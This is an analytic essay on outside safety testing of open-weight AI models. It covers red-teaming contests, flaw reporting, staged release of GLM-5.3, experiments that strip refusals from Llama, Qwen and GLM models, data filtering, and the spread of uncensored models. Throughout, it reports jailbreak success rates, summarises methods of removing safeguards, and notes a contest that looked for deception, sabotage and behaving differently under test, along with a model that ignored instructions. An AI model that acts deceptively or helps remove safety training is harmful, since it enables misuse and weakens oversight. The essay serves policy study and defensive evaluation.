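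The organizers were looking for subtle failures, such as a model that deceives its user, sabotages a task or behaves differently when it notices a test. Holistic AI (2025), a company that sells AI governance products, won $50,000 with University College London for comparing tests of the model alone with tests of agents built on it. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* (ndurner) describes another project presented at the closing workshop, in which two participants showed that gpt-oss could mistake false reasoning in a user's prompt for its own. They confirmed this by using the weights to examine the model's internal calculations. The attack also worked on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model.

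OpenAI had promised to publish a report after the contest, along with a set of tests based on the confirmed findings. Neither is easy to find, and it is unclear whether OpenAI published them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) discusses gpt-oss at length but does not mention the contest. OpenAI may have used the findings privately, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

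The same account shows that OpenAI can document how it responds to outsiders. Before releasing gpt-oss, it asked three independent expert groups to review its dangerous fine-tuning experiments over several weeks. It adopted many of their recommendations, listed which ones, and explained why it rejected the rest. The reviewers had a named contact and a narrow question, and OpenAI had not yet made its release decision. Kaggle entrants had neither a named contact nor a narrow question, and their contest began on the day OpenAI released the weights.

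### Do reports make a developer spend more?

If acting on reports takes staff, outside testing should complement developers' own safety investment. The OLMo bounty supports part of this argument. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review and warn that models with wider uses will need judges with specialized knowledge of law, medicine or local culture.

But they also argue that a developer that isn't prepared to judge reports about some use of its model should consider the cheaper option of prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. Ai2 did something similar with legal advice, adding a disclaimer instead of trying to improve OLMo's answers. A report can therefore lead a developer to claim less for its model instead of spending more to improve it.

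Public contests are also a cheap way to search for flaws. The OLMo organizers paid about $37 in bounties per report received, and OpenAI paid for ten entries out of more than 600. A company could use such contests to replace some of its own testers. Nothing published about either contest shows that this happened, or that either developer hired more staff because of the reports. OpenAI did extensive testing before its contest, which suggests that the prospect of outside help did not lead it to skip its own testing.

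The argument that public testing complements a developer's own safety investment also assumes that the developer gains from fixing the flaws testers report, because otherwise it will spend nothing on fixes. Weedon (2025) raised this concern in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, two days after the gpt-oss contest opened. Weedon, who has led safety and red-teaming work at technology companies, welcomed the contest but asked OpenAI to explain which findings it would prioritize and whether they would lead to "meaningful changes or merely documentation." Without that information, she wrote, outsiders can't distinguish real safety work from "accountability theater."

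A bounty with public rules gives the developer some reason to respond. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* told OLMo testers that a change to the model's documentation would earn them a bounty, which tied payment to the developer's response. The gpt-oss prizes depended on the judges' scores, and OpenAI could pay every winner without changing the model.

### Reporting a flaw outside a contest

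Someone who discovers a flaw at any other time has to work out where to send it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most had no field for details that developers need, such as the exact version of the model and how the tester accessed it.

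Four of the 12 systems belonged to Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and each took reports only about its owner's products. The other eight accepted reports about any AI system, so a tester could use them to report a flaw in a Mistral or DeepSeek model. Those eight can record a flaw and sometimes pass it on, but they can't retrain the model. Longpre and colleagues chose the most prominent systems, so other open-weight developers may have channels that the comparison left out.

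A jailbreak often works on models from several developers, and the person who finds it usually has to notify each one separately. Longpre and colleagues built a form, also called FLARE-AI, that can send one report to several developers and databases at once, though it doesn't oblige any of them to respond.

Testers also want legal protection. Software companies and hackers took decades to develop customs under which someone who reports a flaw in good faith can expect to be thanked rather than prosecuted. McGregor and colleagues want a similar safe harbor for people who test AI models, even where the developer has no reporting program. Open weights reduce the need for this protection, since a person testing a model on their own computer has no account for the developer to close and isn't entering anyone else's system. They may still have to worry about the model's license or laws against possessing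 some of the material it could produce.

Bounties also exist for the software that runs open models. Trend Micro reported that entrants in a 2026 round of Pwn2Own, a contest that pays hackers for breaking into widely used products, attacked LM Studio and Ollama, two programs for running models on one's own computer. A flaw in such a program can endanger anyone who uses it, but an ordinary software update can fix it. The contest didn't pay for getting a model to misbehave.

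### What entrants and prizes leave out

People chose to enter these contests and looked for what interested them. The advice to OLMo testers ranked six strategies from easy to hard, with finding a hazardous everyday use first, testing how the model treats groups that no benchmark covers third, and defeating the filter fifth. Most submissions nevertheless tried to get past the guardrails, which is unsurprising at a hacking conference.

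Prizes also changed what people did, even within a weekend. The OLMo judges introduced the $50 bounty on the first day to encourage people who had found a single interesting failure. Testers submitted so many jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying for single examples that evening and paid $500 only for proof of a general weakness. Farley then learned to write programs that ran 100 prompts at a time. In the gpt-oss contest, the points for novelty gave entrants little reason to check whether known problems persisted. Weedon noted that the list of topics didn't emphasize child sexual abuse material, misinformation or emotional dependence on chatbots, all of which were already causing concern.

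The number of flaws found in such a contest is therefore a poor measure of how often a model fails in ordinary use. For OLMo, the organizers deliberately made flaws easy to find. They wrote claims into the model card that no model could meet and left out known risks, so some of the flaws participants reported were missing from the card but already familiar to researchers.

Neither exercise had a comparison group of the developer's own testers. Ai2 or OpenAI could have given its red team the same model for the same period and compared the two lists of findings to see whether the crowd caught things that staff would have missed. Sven Cattell, who led the OLMo event for AI Village, wrote in DEF CON Franklin's almanac that hackers had produced better tests on security topics than the existing ones, but that public red-teaming of a model isn't really possible while its documentation is so poor.

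At the OLMo event, Shea-Blymyer got his first bounty partly by switching between English, Japanese and Korean. The next day the organizers required all reports to be in English, because the judges had trouble grading the other languages. This rule worked against the best theoretical reason to involve outsiders, which is that some of them know things the developer's staff don't.

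## What an outside finding can change once weights are released

The OLMo and gpt-oss contests tested models that people could already download. If a contestant had found something dangerous, the developer could have published a warning or trained a better version, but it couldn't have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. Casper and colleagues illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models.

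In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model that people used through ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered and agreed with users too readily and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Four months later, the company released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. If evaluators had found the same problems in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have deleted the files from its own page, but the copies people had already downloaded would have kept working.

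Nobody knows how many copies that would have been, because an automated system may download the same model every time it starts, which inflates the download count, and one download can serve a whole company.

The comparison doesn't favor closed models in every respect. GPT-4o's fault came from an update that OpenAI sent to users. A company that runs gpt-oss-120b on its own machines keeps the version it has tested until it decides to change, so no update, good or bad, reaches it without that decision.

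### What can still change, and who has to act

A finding can still lead to five kinds of change after release.

| What changes | Who has to act | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| The next version | The developer trains and publishes it, then each host and downloader switches | People whose host or employer switches |
| Filters around the model | Each hosting company | That host's customers, and anyone they might have harmed |
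| Warnings | The developer or the tester publishes one, and users read it | Careful users |
| Availability on a sharing site | The site, or the account that posted the model | People who don't have a copy and don't find another |
| Defenses elsewhere | Whoever runs the system under threat, such as a software maintainer | Everyone who relies on that system, whichever model an attacker uses |

Hosts can act fastest, because they can add or adjust a filter without retraining the model. But a customer who dislikes the filter can move to another host, or download the weights and run them without it.

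How soon a developer can fix a problem in a later version depends on whether the problem lies in what the model knows or in how it responds. CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the US models it was compared with. Z.ai could train its next model to refuse more of those questions. Removing the knowledge behind the answers would be much harder, since Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has learned it. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, started from the same base as GLM-5.2, and according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, all the improvements came from later training. Fixing a problem with what a model knows may therefore have to wait for a new base model.

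To remove a model, a sharing site has to find every copy. Casper and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify models that break their rules. Researchers have developed ways to tell from weights alone whether one model descends from another, and a site could use them to look for renamed copies of a withdrawn model.

Improving defenses outside the model is the only change on the list that works against someone who deliberately keeps an unsafe copy. If testers show that an open-weight model can attack a particular browser, the browser's maker can fix the weakness, and that attack will fail whichever version of the model the attacker has. This work falls on people who had no part in building the model, including the overloaded volunteers who maintain much open-source software.

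### Do users easily upgrade?

Meta's comparison with open-source software assumes that people can "easily upgrade" to safer versions. Upgrading a model can be technically simple. GLM-5.3 has the same architecture as GLM-5.2, so a company that runs the older model can run the newer one on the same machines. It has to download at least 217 GB, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), but that is not a great burden if it already owns the hardware.

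A bigger obstacle is that an upgrade can bring other changes along with the fix. A security patch for OpenSSL may change a few lines and leave everything else as it was, but a new model can answer any question differently, so a business has to retest whatever it built on the old one. The license terms may change too. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT license, which allows almost any use, but KIberblick reported that GLM-5.3 came with a different license.

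The latest version may also be more dangerous. On ExploitBench, the browser-attack test, Z.ai measured 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 54.4% for GLM-5.3. A host that switched to GLM-5.3 hoping for better refusals would also get a model that scored more than twice as high on building attacks. Software updates can add new flaws too, but a software developer can usually release a security fix without new features, while developers of open-weight models often release safety fixes and new capabilities together.

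The best test of Meta's premise would be to compare an old version's downloads before and after its replacement, and to record when people rebuilt their derivatives. Nobody appears to have published that data, and individual model pages don't provide it. In early September 2026, little more than a week after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the model's Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month, but not how many of the people downloading it had stopped using GLM-5.2. The page also listed 40 derivatives, mostly compressed copies, which their owners would have to rebuild if Z.ai corrected the original.

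Only five of the ten most downloaded text models listed by the Centre for Future Generations were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, which is some indirect evidence that old models stay popular. But some of the other five may have been small models that do one job well and have no safer replacement, so we can't tell from the list how many people were ignoring an available correction.

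### The attempted recall of Stable Diffusion 1.5

In October 2022, the company Runway posted Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator, on Hugging Face. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the collection of web images that supplied the model's training data, included more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. His report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 where feasible, unless someone had added safety measures.

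Runway removed the model from Hugging Face in August 2024, eight months after the report, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the report was the reason. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working. Another account then posted a copy on Hugging Face under the model's name and described it as a mirror of the removed page. Users could fix their programs by switching to the copy's address.

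The removal failed partly because people already had copies that neither Runway nor Hugging Face could recall. But Hugging Face could have refused to host the mirror, which would have made the model somewhat harder to find, especially for casual users and for software that downloads models automatically.

Newer versions of Stable Diffusion had been available since November 2022, so users also had nearly two years to upgrade before the removal. To make version 2.0 safer, Stability AI had filtered explicit images out of the training data, and many users stayed with 1.5 because they disliked the results. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and people who want such a tool have no reason to switch to a corrected version.

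Stable Diffusion is only one case, and image generators may have unusually loyal users. A bank that runs a language model has stronger reasons to replace a version with known faults. Meta's premise is therefore more plausible for ordinary businesses than for the people who pose the greatest danger.

### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

The main reply to this is staged release, in which a developer gives selected testers or users access before publishing the weights. The developer can then still change the model or decide not to publish the weights.

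On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release before.

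The delay applied only to the largest model's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists GLM-5.3 as already available through Z.ai's subscriptions and API. It also reports that Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the larger model's weights were still to come.

Z.ai doesn't appear to have named the partners in the two-week review. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, but they had finished their trials when Z.ai announced the model. In those trials, the groups used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. The article calls this red-teaming, but the flaws were in other people's software, so the results show how capable the model is and give little idea of how well its safeguards work.

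It is also unclear what the review found or whether it changed anything. In early September, the model card included no results from the review, and its cyber scores were the same ones Z.ai had announced on August 14 (84.5% for finding known flaws and 54.4% for building attacks). If the partners' findings led Z.ai to retrain the model during those two weeks, Z.ai didn't publish new measurements.

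Some of Z.ai's safeguards could not carry over once the delay ended and the weights were released. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. Z.ai also planned to offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users, a restriction it could enforce on its own service. Axios reported that the company acknowledged it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model after release.

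The most detailed outside findings came later. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after GLM-5.3's weights appeared. Fasano and colleagues, who tested the model for Anthropic, published theirs after 32 days. They got past its safeguards at least 64% of the time and judged that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards." After two months, the security company Irregular reported that the model had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. GLM-5.3 had also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

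On October 30, 63 days after release, Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai had announced a similar result on the day of release. The institute's rating gave governments and companies independent evidence for a claim that they had been relying on the developer for, but it came too late to influence the release.

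### Was two weeks long enough?

Governments can work faster than that. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The British and American AI institutes published a joint assessment on July 23. They found that Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting to build attacks or carry out offensive operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models.

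This speed made the evaluation less thorough. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) called the results preliminary and explained that the way Moonshot hosted the model had limited which tests were possible. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber skill came from a single set of 41 tasks. After the results came out, Moonshot had only four days until its planned release date, which is very little time to retrain a model of that size and check that the retraining worked.

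Critics of Z.ai's delay mostly questioned what any delay could achieve. Those cited by Baptista and Chen said safeguards become harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model, which would be equally true after two months. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such strong cyber skills would probably make threats grow faster. He runs a competitor, but Z.ai had also said that the model's skills created risks.

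Two weeks may have been a long time by Z.ai's standards. Nathan Lambert estimated in his newsletter Interconnects (*GLM-5.3*) that the company probably takes days to release a finished model, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. He gave this as one reason Chinese developers keep up with American ones. A long delay would reduce that advantage for Z.ai.

Two weeks is very little time for the people who have to repair software. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it had disclosed 53 of the 2,436 flaws its partners had found and was keeping the other 2,383 secret, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Once the weights were public, anyone with the hardware could use the same model to look for the same flaws. AISI had estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. If GLM-5.3 was about as far behind, the two-week delay added between 7% and 12%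 to the time defenders already had.

A developer could also make better use of a delay by offering fine-tuning as a service before it publishes the weights and watching what people try to do, as Casper and colleagues point out. They suggest letting users train on any data at this stage, so that the developer sees realistic misuse while it can still change its plans. Outside testers could also try to train away the model's refusals, as OpenAI itself did with gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

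More ambitious schemes would let a developer withdraw a model that people partly run themselves. In a split deployment, users run some of the model's layers and the developer keeps the rest on its own servers, so it can cut off access if testers find something serious. But the two parts have to exchange data for every piece of text, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also publish the weights in encrypted form and keep control of the inputs, but current methods can handle models with only tens of millions of weights, far fewer than GLM-5.3's 753 billion.

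### The same finding at three moments

On July 17, CAISI published its finding that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed users to build cyberattacks. Z.ai had released the weights on June 16, so by then it could change its own service and hope that other hosts did the same, but it couldn't change private copies. If it had received the finding before the release, it could have trained the model further, delayed the release or kept the weights private, and any of these choices would have applied to everyone.

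The finding could still influence GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai released six weeks later, probably enough time for more refusal training. If Z.ai did any in response, it had little effect, given how easily Fasano and colleagues got past the new model's safeguards. But they used different tests from CAISI's, so their results can't show whether GLM-5.3's safeguards were stronger or weaker than GLM-5.2's.

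Even a finding made before release can come too late for some repairs. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its data filtering didn't work, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. Two weeks of outside testing can improve refusals and filters, but that isn't enough time to retrain the model.

Suppose people will use a model evenly over 12 months. If testers find a fault before release, the developer can fix it for all 12 months of use. Now suppose they find it two months after release, the developer needs another month to publish a correction, and 60% of use moves to the new version at once. The correction then covers 60% of the remaining nine months, which equals 5.4 months of use, or 45% of the total. It gives no protection against a misuser who keeps the old version.

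This changes the earlier crowding-out calculation, in which a developer that wanted 10 units of safety work cut its own spending to 7 when outsiders contributed 3. If work after release is worth only 45% as much as work before it, the outsiders' 3 units count as 1.35, and the developer spends 8.65. For deliberate misuse, the outsiders' units count as almost nothing, so the developer should spend nearly the full 10. A developer could sensibly leave some everyday faults for outsiders to find after release, but not dangers involving weapons or cyberattacks.

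Invited testing before release is different because a partner can do work that the developer would otherwise pay its own staff to do. Z.ai has not published anything that shows whether its partners' testing replaced any of its own or added to it. For outsiders to take over part of this work, a developer has to give them early access and leave itself enough time to retrain the model, neither of which requires releasing the weights.

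## Experiments on how long safeguards survive modification

When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the weights included the model's trained refusals, but the screening and monitoring remained on the company's own service. Trained refusals are the main protection built into most open-weight models. Researchers have tested how long these refusals last by modifying models and measuring the results.

### Ten models with and without their refusals

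Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI used their Safety Gap Toolkit to remove the safeguards from copies of ten models and compare the copies with the originals. Five of the models came from Meta's Llama 3 family and had between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. The other five came from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family and had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion. All ten date from 2024 and are well behind today's best models.

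A model can help with a weapon only if it has the relevant knowledge and answers the request, so the researchers measured both. To measure knowledge, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which are harmless but serve as a proxy for dangerous expertise. They counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal couldn't hide its knowledge. To measure compliance, they had an AI model write 1,111 openly dangerous requests, and an automated judge decided whether each reply complied.

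Multiplying the two scores gives what the researchers call effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is how much that number rises when the safeguards come off:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

safety gap = capability after removal − capability before removal

In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with the dangerous requests from typically under 5% to up to 95%.

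If we apply those two compliance rates to the smallest and largest models in the family, the smallest model's score rises from about 0.03 to 0.52 and the largest model's from about 0.04 to 0.81. The gap is about 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest. The measured figures varied with the model and the removal method, but the gap widened with model size in both families.

A developer who tested only the original models could have concluded that its largest model was no more dangerous than its smallest. The larger Llama models contained more knowledge but also refused more reliably, so scores stayed roughly level as size increased, and below 0.05 in most cases. The exception was a 70-billion-weight model that complied unusually often even before modification.

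Removing the safeguards sometimes made a model worse at other things. Removing them by further training lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while editing the weights directly hardly changed the quality.

The scores aren't probabilities that a model will help someone build a weapon, since a model that guessed at random among four answers and never refused would still score 0.25. The scores would also overstate the danger if a model did well on harmless questions and badly on dangerous ones. The largest Llama model was too big for the researchers' usual setup, so they tested a compressed copy and used only one of the two removal methods.

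People can also weaken refusals by accident. Earlier experiments found that even further training on harmless examples can make a model less safe, so Dombrowski and colleagues included such training in their study. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its own contracts could remove some of the developer's safety training without knowing it.

### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

Two years of progress in AI don't seem to have made refusals much more durable. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post by someone who usually argues for running models on one's own machines, describes tests that Fasano and colleagues reported in September 2026. They tried three techniques against GLM-5.3's safeguards, each 50 times per variant in a simulated setting, and the techniques succeeded 64%, 92% and 100% of the time. Only the 100% rate is for a model whose weights had been modified.

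The table compares the modified GLM-5.3 with the Llama models in the FAR.AI study. The Llama models were tested on different requests, so the comparison is rough.

| | Llama 3 models (2024) | GLM-5.3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 to 405 billion | 753 billion |
| Harmful requests refused before modification | Typically more than 95% | More than 90% |
| Harmful requests refused afterward | As few as 5% | 2% to 12% |
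| Effect on knowledge | Very little | No drop on science questions |

The computing for Anthropic's modification of GLM-5.3 cost less than $5,000, and Vonk reports that the company estimates an experienced team could do it for about a quarter of that. The model's size was evidently not a major obstacle, though running the modified version still takes data-center hardware. Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights for two weeks, partly to strengthen these safeguards.

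Anthropic has a commercial interest here, but this result is easier to check than most because anyone with the weights and a few thousand dollars can repeat the experiment. Other people posted modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release.

Losing the refusals also matters more in GLM-5.3 because the model can carry out much of an attack itself. The FAR.AI study measured whether Llama models could answer exam questions, whereas GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on a component of the Chrome browser in 50 of Anthropic's 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the public, did so in 56. CAISI found a wider gap on a version of the test that gave partial credit and counted the best of three attempts, with GLM-5.3 scoring 61.1% and the best US model 100%.

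### Why refusals are shallow

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during its main training, on trillions of small pieces of text. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. It trains the model to withhold some answers, but the knowledge behind those answers stays in the weights. This is why the Llama models' accuracy barely changed when their refusals disappeared. Someone reversing refusal training only has to change how the model responds to requests, without teaching it any biology.

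Researchers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from finished models through "unlearning", but this hasn't worked very well so far. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review with advisers from 30 countries, cites several studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the unlearning (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). A hundred examples are too few to teach a model virology, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights and the unlearning had only made it harder to reach.

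Developers can also use tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make a model harder to retrain for harm. The Llama and Qwen models hadn't been trained this way, so the FAR.AI study can't show how much it would have helped. But Dombrowski and colleagues cite follow-up research that found two such methods fairly brittle. Small changes to the attacker's retraining setup defeated safeguards that had looked resistant in their inventors' own tests.

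Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can at best make harmful modification too burdensome to be worth doing. Because one person can modify a model and share the result, the safeguard has to deter the most determined and best-funded person who would give the modified model away. A cost of $100,000 would stop nearly all misusers if each had to modify their own copy, but it might not stop that person.

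### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer can instead remove dangerous documents from the training data, so that the model never learns what they contain. Anyone who wants to add that knowledge has to find the missing material and train the model on it, which takes more data and expertise than changing how the model responds. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which sets out research priorities agreed at a meeting in May 2026, calls data filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release." Its contributors include staff from Meta and Alibaba.

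The main example of successful filtering is a 2025 experiment by O'Brien and others, which Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, describe in their review. The experimenters filtered the training documents in several stages and trained models on what was left. The models had significantly less knowledge of topics related to biological threats, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. For a model that costs $50 million in computing to train, that would be less than $500,000. The filter also removed many harmless documents, which could be a serious loss for a developer that wants its model to be good at biology.

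OpenAI had less success. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and others found the company's filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, and suggest that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how a developer carries it out. It is hard to be more precise because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to remove it. Outsiders can measure what knowledge remains in a model, but they need those details to work out why a filter failed.

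The results also depend on the kind of harm. Filtering seems to last longest when the developer removes material on a whole field of science or engineering. It has been less durable against simple behavior, such as toxic language, and against knowledge of very narrow scientific topics. A model can relearn toxic language from a few examples but needs a lot of text to learn a scientific field.

Cybersecurity is probably the hardest case. Repairing a flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers would also make the model worse at ordinary programming. Developers earn money from models that are good at programming, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues give this as an example of how limiting a model's abilities can conflict with commercial aims.

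Z.ai instead had GLM-5.3 practice cyber tasks in controlled environments to get better at finding flaws, Axios reported. Filtering the main training documents wouldn't have prevented this skill, because the company deliberately added it later. Filtering, the best-supported safeguard, is therefore weakest against cyber risk, the danger that outside testers have examined most closely in open-weight models.

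Filtering has practical problems too. A filter that works on English text may miss the same material in another language. Researchers don't yet know whether larger models need stricter filtering. Models can also draw general conclusions from scattered facts, so a model might still learn something dangerous from documents that are each harmless.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can also assume that someone will remove its model's refusals, then test how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this by fine-tuning gpt-oss before its release. Its test was more demanding than the FAR.AI study, which mainly restored the models' compliance and measured what they already knew, because OpenAI also tried to make its model more capable of harm in biology and cybersecurity.

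The modified version of gpt-oss did not reach the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework. This gave the company a reason to release the model even if the refusals didn't survive or the data filter hadn't worked. The refusals could easily disappear, but the model's limited ability would still limit the harm.

The test has weaknesses. OpenAI both set the level and did the fine-tuning, although three outside expert groups reviewed the experiments. OpenAI could also try only the methods available in 2025. Someone who downloads gpt-oss today can use newer training methods and connect the model to better tools.

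Worst-case testing also becomes less useful as models improve. A weak model can pass without durable safeguards. Once a model is dangerous enough to fail, the developer has to keep the weights private, limit the dangerous knowledge the model learns, or release it with protections that people can remove cheaply.

In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in public documents that other leading open-weight developers had tested their models after removing the safeguards. Meta reported that it had assessed Llama for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but published neither its methods nor its results. Alibaba published a short evaluation of Qwen 2.5's responses to requests about subjects such as crime and fraud. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations of R1. Any of these companies may have done more in private. In July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues still listed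 pre-release testing for deliberate retraining as a research priority.

Outsiders can help fill this gap. FAR.AI's toolkit is free, and a group with eight high-end AI chips can use it on models of up to about 300 billion weights. But if outsiders can't get a model's weights until they are published, their test results can't affect the decision to publish.

### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

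Supporters of open release can fairly reply that closed models have shallow refusals too. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) reported that people could strip the safeguards from three closed models that customers could fine-tune at the time (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku), as well as from the open-weight DeepSeek R1. Casper and colleagues note that several of the tampering studies they cite used developers' fine-tuning services. A developer that sells fine-tuning for a closed model therefore can't assume that the model's refusals will survive.

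But a closed developer still has some control. It receives the customer's training examples, so it can inspect them and refuse the job. It can also monitor use, close accounts and withdraw the model. AISI describes these powers as permanently lost once weights are released.

Anthropic's test illustrates the difference. Someone using Claude through Anthropic's API couldn't have tried two of the three techniques, and Claude refused when the researchers used the third. The test doesn't refute the FAR.AI finding, because it didn't involve a fine-tuning service. That finding concerns closed models released in 2024, so it doesn't show how well today's services screen their customers' data.

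### Inventing a safeguard and applying it

Outsiders have done a good deal of the research on durable safeguards. A developer can read it for free, so outside research could plausibly replace its own. But outsiders can't filter the training data for the developer, because filtering has to happen before the main training, when only the developer has the data and decides what goes into the model. Outsiders who want a filtered version of a finished model would have to train a new one.

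Tamper-resistant training can work against misuse only if the developer applies it before first publishing the weights. Anyone can apply it to a downloaded copy and publish the result, but the original stays available. A hospital might choose the hardened copy, but someone who wants help with a weapon will download the original or a version that already lacks refusals.

Outside inventions can therefore lower or raise a developer's spending. Suppose it costs $2 million to invent a good filter and $500,000 to apply it to each new model. A developer that would have invented its own filter saves $2 million when someone else publishes one, but still has to pay $500,000 per model. A developer that wouldn't have filtered at all may now decide that filtering is worth $500,000 per model. Developers disclose so little about filtering that it is hard to tell which case is more common.

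A more durable safeguard could also make safety work more worthwhile for the developer. In the earlier worked example, 40% of a model's use was on copies without safeguards, so the developer wanted only 6 units of safety work instead of 10. Outsiders supplied 3 and the developer supplied the other 3. If a method invented by outsiders cut the unprotected share to 10%, the developer would want 9 units and supply 6 itself, twice as many as before, even though outsiders still supplied 3.

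Some outside research also helps attackers. The Safety Gap Toolkit includes working methods for removing safeguards, because a developer can't measure the gap without them. Researchers had already published those methods, and the FAR.AI team left answers out of its set of dangerous questions. Still, a tool that helps a developer with a small safety team run worst-case tests also helps other people remove safeguards. The developer can prepare for removal only if it runs the test before publishing the weights.

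## Modified models in circulation

Many people who aren't researchers also remove models' refusals, because they want to use or share the modified models. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article on the news site Transformer. The people who make these models belong to the same outside community that companies credit with making open models safer.

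### How many there are

In 2024, Hugging Face listed about 600 models whose refusals someone had removed by editing the weights directly. By late May 2026 it listed more than 6,000, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

Researchers have used wider definitions. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched the site for language models with words such as "uncensored" in their names, tags or descriptions. The search terms included "roleplay," so the total may include models made for writing fiction. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted language models without safeguards, including some that never had any. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), from the AI security company 10a Labs, separated stripped models from compressed copies of them.

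| Source | Date of count | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, whether or not someone removed them | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Models whose names, tags or descriptions suggest removal or role-play | 8,608 |
| Garcia and colleagues | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies | 11,635 |
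| NPR | May 2026 | Models with refusals edited out of the weights | More than 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | More than 6,500 |

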